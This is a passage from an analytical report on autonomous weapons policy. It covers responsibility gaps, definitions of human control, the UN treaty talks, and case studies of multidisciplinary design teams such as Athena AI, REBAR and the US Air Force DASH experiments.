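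A government can also assign responsibility in advance. Britain's senior officers for AI and Wood's handlers accept a role that includes answering for a machine. This closes the gap only if these people have enough time, information and authority to prevent the harm. Otherwise they become scapegoats. The Patriot director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand came close to being one.

Gaps in responsibility are not unique to autonomous weapons. The loss of the Tornado in 2003 had eight contributory factors, and no single person caused it. If Sparrow's argument required one fully responsible individual for every death, it would therefore rule out much existing equipment. It is more convincing as a warning about weapons that learn or that nobody has tested properly. In most other cases, someone made an identifiable decision, such as approving a weapon without knowing its limits or using it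 outside them. Recording who made that decision would shrink the gap considerably, which is one reason to keep the Senate committee's requirement for such records.

### Human control as a substitute for trust

If people can neither predict a weapon nor be sure who will answer for it, one solution is to depend less on trust and keep a person in control. Governments and campaigners describe this in similar-sounding terms:

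| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| American directive | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| British policy | "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| NATO's principles | "clear human responsibility" |
| Senate committee's draft | "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" |
| Many campaigners | "meaningful human control" |

Responsibility is the weakest of these, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that he or she cannot stop. An officer may exercise judgement days before an attack, when deciding where to send a weapon. "Meaningful human control" suggests influence over the attack itself, but it has no agreed definition either.

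A 2022 RUSI paper argues that insisting on meaningful human control is "no longer an adequate response" to doubts about military AI. AI is spreading through all the work of a headquarters, most of which does not involve firing weapons, and more oversight of the technology will not stop people from misusing it. The paper recommends preparing the organisation instead. Commanders should understand their software's data, workings and outputs well enough to challenge it, and armed forces should rethink their training, careers and headquarters.

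This account of how trust develops is persuasive. At Minab people formally approved the strike, and in the case of the Chinese ship nobody seems to have told commanders that a chatbot had produced the intelligence. Both cases would have satisfied a rule that a human must decide. However, the paper sets aside legal and ethical questions, and it builds on earlier work by QinetiQ, a company that helps armed forces deploy new technology. It shows that human control is not enough to make trust warranted, but not that armed forces could safely do without human control.

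Those who want a binding rule see control as a limit on what armed forces may do, whether or not soldiers trust the machine. Human Rights Watch wants the United States to adopt national law and to work for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for limits on the targets, duration and area of others. These limits are easier to verify than "meaningful control" because inspectors can measure, for example, whether a weapon searches only one square kilometre for ten minutes.

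A binding rule would also have to deal with officers who approve targets without examining them. The time spent on each target is a rough but useful test. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can get through 1,000 in less than six hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, so an armed force that wants real review of 1,000 targets a day would need 63 officers working eight-hour shifts. The extra time won't help if officers see only the software's own summary, so they also need independent information. They must also be able to reject a target without damaging their careers.

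Critics of a ban reply that tight human control could lead to deaths when missiles arrive too fast for anyone to assess each one, and that a state which ignored the treaty would gain an advantage. An exception for missile defence, similar to the one in the American directive, can meet the first objection. The second is harder to answer because outside observers may be unable to tell whether software or a person chose a target. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, while the maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 disputes reports that the drone chose its own targets in Libya.

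### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts specific weapons such as blinding lasers. An expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, and its mandate called for a report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text.

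The UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, has given supporters of a treaty another forum. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The vote showed wide support for talks, but a General Assembly resolution does not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

The UN set a goal of reaching a binding agreement by 2026. During the Pentagon's 90-day review, Just Security judged that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, partly because governments still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. A definition limited to machines that act without human supervision may exclude nearly everything now in service, while one that covers any weapon that selects targets may include missile defences that many governments already own.

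### Evidence that the rules change behaviour

There is little direct evidence that any of these rules has changed what armed forces do. The best test of Directive 3000.09 would be how many weapons officials have reviewed, altered or rejected, and how many received waivers, but the Pentagon does not regularly publish these figures.

Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and reads the directive as not currently authorising any. The directive may have prevented such deployments. But commanders might have avoided these weapons even without the directive because they were unreliable, and designers may have kept their systems just inside the semi-autonomous category to avoid the review. The same explanations could apply to Anduril's decision to keep a person in charge of the final attack.

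Specific orders have a clearer record of changing behaviour. When the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire without permission in 2003, the crews stopped firing. The order was easy to understand, and superiors would have noticed any violation at once. But the order also nearly disabled the weapon, so a rule can change behaviour without improving it. The Army's earlier instruction to keep launchers on standby also changed behaviour, and it contributed to Lieutenant White's death.

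General rules are easier to ignore. Israel requires analysts to examine each target independently, but this rule apparently did little to slow the officers who spoke to +972. The Pentagon office that is supposed to apply the department's AI principles is short of staff.

The proposed repository of failures and near misses could provide better evidence. If crews reported incidents consistently, researchers could count them before and after a rule changed. Crews might at first report more incidents because they had only just been asked to, so a rise in the count would not prove that the weapons had become more dangerous. Researchers would also need to know how often crews had used each weapon, and the Pentagon would have to let them see the data.

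## Multidisciplinary design teams: case studies and their results

The American directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. Engineers can build these controls and lawyers can specify what an operator must be able to stop, but neither profession learns much about how a tired crew reads a screen. The loss of the Tornado in 2003 involved software criteria, crew training, missing communications equipment and IFF codes, which are the work of different specialists. Many researchers therefore recommend design teams that mix disciplines and include future users. Most of the evidence on such teams comes from people who took part in them.

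### Designing a drone that proposes targets

Take the drone that marks armoured vehicles again, this time before anyone has built it. Detection software gives each object a score and marks those above a threshold. Suppose engineers try two thresholds on 100 armoured vehicles and 900 other vehicles:

| Threshold | Armoured vehicles marked | Other vehicles marked | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 10 | 0.93 |
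| High | 80 | 1 | 0.88 |

Engineers who only want the best F1 score would choose the low threshold. It finds 15 more armoured vehicles, but it also marks nine more vehicles that may carry civilians. A lawyer can explain the duty to verify targets, but the law sets no error rate. An ethicist would ask who bears the risk, since a missed tank endangers the drone's own side and a false mark endangers people who may have no part in the war.

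The choice also depends on how many false marks the crew will catch, which engineers have to guess unless a psychologist measures it. If crews reject eight of the ten false marks at the low threshold, two get through. At the high threshold only one mark in 81 is false, and crews who have stopped looking for mistakes may let it through. If they do, the difference between the thresholds is one false mark instead of nine. But if crews are rushed and reject only two of the ten at the low threshold, eight get through.

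Testers can identify the conditions in which the drone's accuracy falls, and engineers can try to make the software recognise those conditions and draw a dashed outline on the display instead of a solid one. A psychologist can then check whether crews notice the difference. If the psychologist joins after a contract has fixed the display's design, the team may only be able to add a warning to the manual.

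The team must also decide when the drone should hand a decision to its crew. Engineers might program it to do so whenever its confidence is low. A serving operator would point out that jamming may have cut the radio link by then, and that someone watching five drones can't answer five requests at once. A team without an operator may discover these problems only in field trials.

Crews need to practise with both correct and incorrect marks, and operators know how much time a unit really has for such training. One of Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's interviewees recalled adding automation to help users, "but then we didn't give them sufficient training".

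Different specialists need different records of a drone attack. Engineers want to know what the camera captured and how the software scored it. Lawyers want to know who approved the attack and what was on the crew's screen, and psychologists want to know how long the crew looked at it. If nobody consults the lawyers until after an accident, the drone may have stored its position every second but no image of the screen.

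Testers need to join the design team early too, because they cannot test "reliable in poor visibility" until somebody defines poor visibility. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) broke five broad principles, including reliability and traceability, into 135 measurable behaviours for a simulated drone that searches for targets such as mobile radars. In their example for vehicle detection, the drone passes if its software detects the vehicle with at least 35 percent confidence in half of the video frames that show it. Their system also logs the software's detections separately from its decisions.

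In *REBAR*, a drone's score can rise when it performs worse. Each test has a difficulty rating, and the score for a run is the lowest rating among the tests the drone passed. In one example, a drone passes tests rated 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30. On the next run it fails the easiest test, and its score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure falls from 100 to 66 percent, but an official who looked only at the score would prefer the worse run.

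### Athena AI and the Australian method

In 2021 Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of the country's defence department, published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which grew out of a workshop with more than 100 people from 45 organisations. Project teams using the method ask who is responsible for the AI and how people can control it, trust it, use it lawfully and record its actions. The method also includes a checklist and a matrix for tracking ethical risks.

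*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how a small Australian company developed Athena AI, software that warns an operator not to attack certain people and objects, such as someone who is surrendering or a building with a protected symbol. The company's team included former military personnel, technologists and a data scientist. They worked with government scientists, philosophers, military ethicists and legal researchers.

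A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which people had to make difficult decisions when intelligence was limited. The team used them to plan the first user interface and the rules behind it. Workshops in 2019 then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also keeps a risk matrix that lists each ethical risk, what to do about it, who must do it and by when.

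Roberson and colleagues report that the team added to the AI's training to reduce ethical risks and can trace every neural network to its training data and test results. They also report that operators can see the reasoning behind the software's output, including the probability of blast damage and the AI's confidence. But they don't compare these features with an earlier design or name any feature that was removed because of the lawyers or ethicists. Engineers might have added some of the reported features anyway, since good records of training data also help them find faults.

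The company's co-founder, Stephen Bornstein, and staff of the research centre that worked with the company co-wrote the article, so it is not an independent evaluation. The project is not an independent test of the method either, because it began in 2018 and some of its tools went into the method published three years later.

### Whether the labels help

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues at the University of New South Wales later tested whether labels like Athena AI's improve decisions. They showed 81 trainee officers short videos of a person approaching or passing friendly troops, and the trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some videos had a correct label, some a wrong one and some none.

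The labels had no significant effect. In clear footage, trainees made the right decision about 79 percent of the time with correct labels, 78 percent with none and 76 percent with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so they blurred it for a second group, but still found no significant effect.

Trainees often chose to shoot a person in military clothing who was holding an oddly shaped camera, a serious mistake that a good label ought to prevent. The researchers used a model to estimate that, when the footage was clear but the label was wrong, trainees chose correctly 94 percent of the time if the person carried a rifle and 32 percent of the time if the person carried the camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve the trainees' choices.

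This result doesn't show that Athena AI is useless, because the labels were imitations and about half of them were wrong. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Bornstein gives a more favourable account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, an interview that followed the company's sale to an American firm. Bornstein said that government scientists had tested the software with soldiers who direct air strikes, and that it made the soldiers' decisions faster and more lawful, but the interview gives no figures. Civilians and protected people changed roles during that exercise, so the software may have had more chances to help than in the trainees' simple videos.

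### One operator and 17 vehicles

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) reports the first formal application of the published method, to a command system that did not yet exist. The system was based on a research prototype from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, the prototype let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, a job that would normally take about 68 people. Gaetjens and colleagues watched a demonstration, consulted specialists and worked through the method's 20 topics.

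The multidisciplinary team raised questions that engineers alone might have missed. Future versions of the system could hide information from an operator who is under stress. That might improve the operator's concentration, but it is unclear whether the operator should be held responsible for a mistake that the hidden information would have prevented. The prototype also offers a fixed menu of "plays", such as searching an area, so an operator who thinks of a better plan may have no way to order it. Gaetjens and colleagues suggest that a less efficient algorithm may sometimes be preferable if it fits better with how people ought to make decisions.

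The study produced recommendations and seven risk scenarios for future designers, but no change to a working system. It also relied partly on supporters of the method, since the six specialists consulted included Devitt, who helped write it, and Shanahan.

### British projects and the search for measures

Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which also produced Krause's review, began with broader discussions. *Trust Me?* (McGarry, 2021) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, of whom 16 came from universities, five from industry and one from the media. They concluded that trust is a "distributed concern", spread across users, developers, regulators and others. That describes the problem reasonably well, but no one on the list of participants came from the armed forces.

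For a study combining social science with computer science, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interviewed ten people in defence, who spoke about trust in three ways. Some described handing over control completely, especially more junior people in land forces, who had learned to follow orders without question. Others, often in technical or intelligence jobs, kept adjusting their trust as they worked with a system. Pilots tended to trust their own skills and wanted to be able to take over.

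These differences matter for design because a pilot will want a way to override the machine, while a soldier who expects any approved equipment to work may need a prompt to check it. Technical knowledge doesn't remove the problem. One interviewee, who works with underwater vehicles and knows how engineers program them, admitted to treating them like sheepdogs with their own instincts. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard recommend involving users throughout design and giving explanations in their language, but do not report any system that changed as a result.

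Another British project, ATRACT, is developing a drone to help medics decide which battlefield casualties to treat first. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), it is a three-year proof of concept by researchers at four universities, who complete an ethics checklist at regular intervals. Edge Hill University says that the team's skills include robotics, computer vision and military ethics, and that the project borrows from the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* presents the framework while development is under way, so it cannot show whether the checklist leads to better treatment.

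A team also needs a way to tell whether its design has worked. *Designing for Trust* (Rigsbee, Basantis and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding measures of "operational trust", meaning trust in autonomous systems during missions. It presents this as a start on identifying such measures. The paper draws on design research, including studies of why brainstorming groups can be less productive than expected. This is a practical concern for the armed forces, where a junior operator might not contradict a colonel in a meeting. Asking people to write down their ideas separately before discussing them could help.

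### Developers working beside operators

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of short experiments called DASH, in which developers and operators worked on software for managing battles. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first, in April, when the two groups spent two weeks building prototypes together in Las Vegas. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the second, in August, also involved human performance researchers and a combat training squadron.

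The software produced plans faster than people did, but some would not have worked. In TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, an officer gives the example of a plan that matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. A strike planner would probably spot this quickly, but a programmer might not know to look for it. It is better to find such a fault during a test in Las Vegas than in a war, but two weeks is too short to learn what crews will overlook after months of good results.

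Ukrainian drone manufacturers such as Aero Center work closer to combat, so they can learn quickly when their software fails. But this feedback comes mainly from users. Civilians whom the software might mistake for soldiers have no comparable way to report a fault, so a lawyer or ethicist may have to represent their interests.

### Obstacles to joint design

Secrecy makes it hard to assemble a mixed team. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard needed a year to complete ten interviews, and their interviewees could not discuss some subjects. The two researchers still called their access "an unusual privilege". Allies also keep secrets from each other. The prototype that Gaetjens and colleagues studied contained components from several countries, which did not fully reveal how their components worked, and this made exhaustive testing extremely difficult, if not impossible. An ethicist without a security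 clearance may have to judge a system from a simplified description and miss important details.

A small software company that is new to defence may have good engineers but nobody who knows the laws of war. Roberson and colleagues note that responsible design takes time and money, and that companies work to shorter schedules than universities do. Athena AI's developers got help from a firm that specialises in legal reviews of weapons, but a company waiting for its first defence contract may not be able to afford this.

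Disciplines also differ in what they mean by "trust". *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops held in 2023 and 2024, reports that computer scientists tend to treat trust as a variable to model, while psychologists separate judgements of competence from emotional bonds. Philosophers ask what moral obligations trust involves, and sociologists study the norms and institutions that support it. On the drone project, these specialists could all agree to "increase trust" and then work toward different goals.

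Tielman and colleagues wanted participants to understand what each other meant by "trust", without having to agree on one definition. Assaad, summarising the Australian workshop, reports that arguments over the word are delaying practical work, and recommends agreeing on a vocabulary for each setting. A design team with a deadline would do better to follow Assaad. It could also leave the word out of its requirements and specify, for example, how many wrong marks a crew should catch.

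Even a good team can fail if lawyers and users join the work too late. Roberson and colleagues observe that Article 36 reviews usually happen late in procurement, when lawyers can approve or reject a weapon but have little chance to improve it. Developers often consult users late too. ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024) lists questions for testers, beginning with whether a tool solves the right problem for the right people at the right time. If nobody asks operators this until the tool is finished, and they answer no, the developers have to start again.

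### Delay and empty approval

Adding specialists to a design team has required only modest staff and time in the known cases, though an army in a hurry may object to more meetings. Gaetjens and colleagues' study took one full-time post for three months, and Athena AI's workshops ran alongside development. Early advice can also save time, because changing a solid outline to a dashed one is much easier before the drone is in service. Delay is more likely when every specialist can demand changes and nobody has the authority to choose between them.

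A more serious objection is that ethicists and lawyers may lend their approval to a system without changing it. Their presence has commercial value, and Roberson and colleagues say the reputation Athena AI built through this process led to business growth. Suppliers may also reach reassuring conclusions about their own kind of product. Anneken and Burkart, who work for the sensor maker Hensoldt and a German research institute, conclude in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) that carefully designed AI assistance can fit ethical principles well. They insist that a person must make the final decision, but that safeguard failed at Minab.

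The best response is to give these specialists some power and record how they use it. A lawyer who can stop a project at a milestone is harder to ignore than one who only attends a workshop. Athena AI's risk matrix, which names people and sets deadlines, is a good start, but outsiders would need to see which entries led to a change. Roberson and colleagues also want armed forces to require ethical design when they buy and test technology, which would stop careful companies from losing contracts to cheaper rivals that skip it.

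### No comparison with ordinary teams

None of these studies compares a system designed by a mixed team with a similar one designed by engineers alone. The experiment with trainee officers compared labels, and the Air Force compared software with people. Auto-GCAS is probably the best success story for involving users, but nobody built a version without the pilots' help to compare it with.

Comparing existing projects would not show whether multidisciplinary teams make products better. Companies that invite ethicists and psychologists may also be more careful or better funded, and their products might be better for those reasons.

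The drone's display is small enough to make a fair comparison feasible. Researchers could give 12 teams of engineers the same detection software, budget and deadline, and add a psychologist and a serving operator to six of them, chosen at random. Crews who had no part in the design would then use all 12 displays on the same mixture of right and wrong marks, and researchers would count how many wrong marks the crews accepted and how many right ones they rejected. With 12 teams, the trial would reveal only a large difference, but it would still provide better evidence than any team's account of its own work. The Air Force already brings developers and operators together for two weeks at a time, so it could run such a trial at little extra cost.
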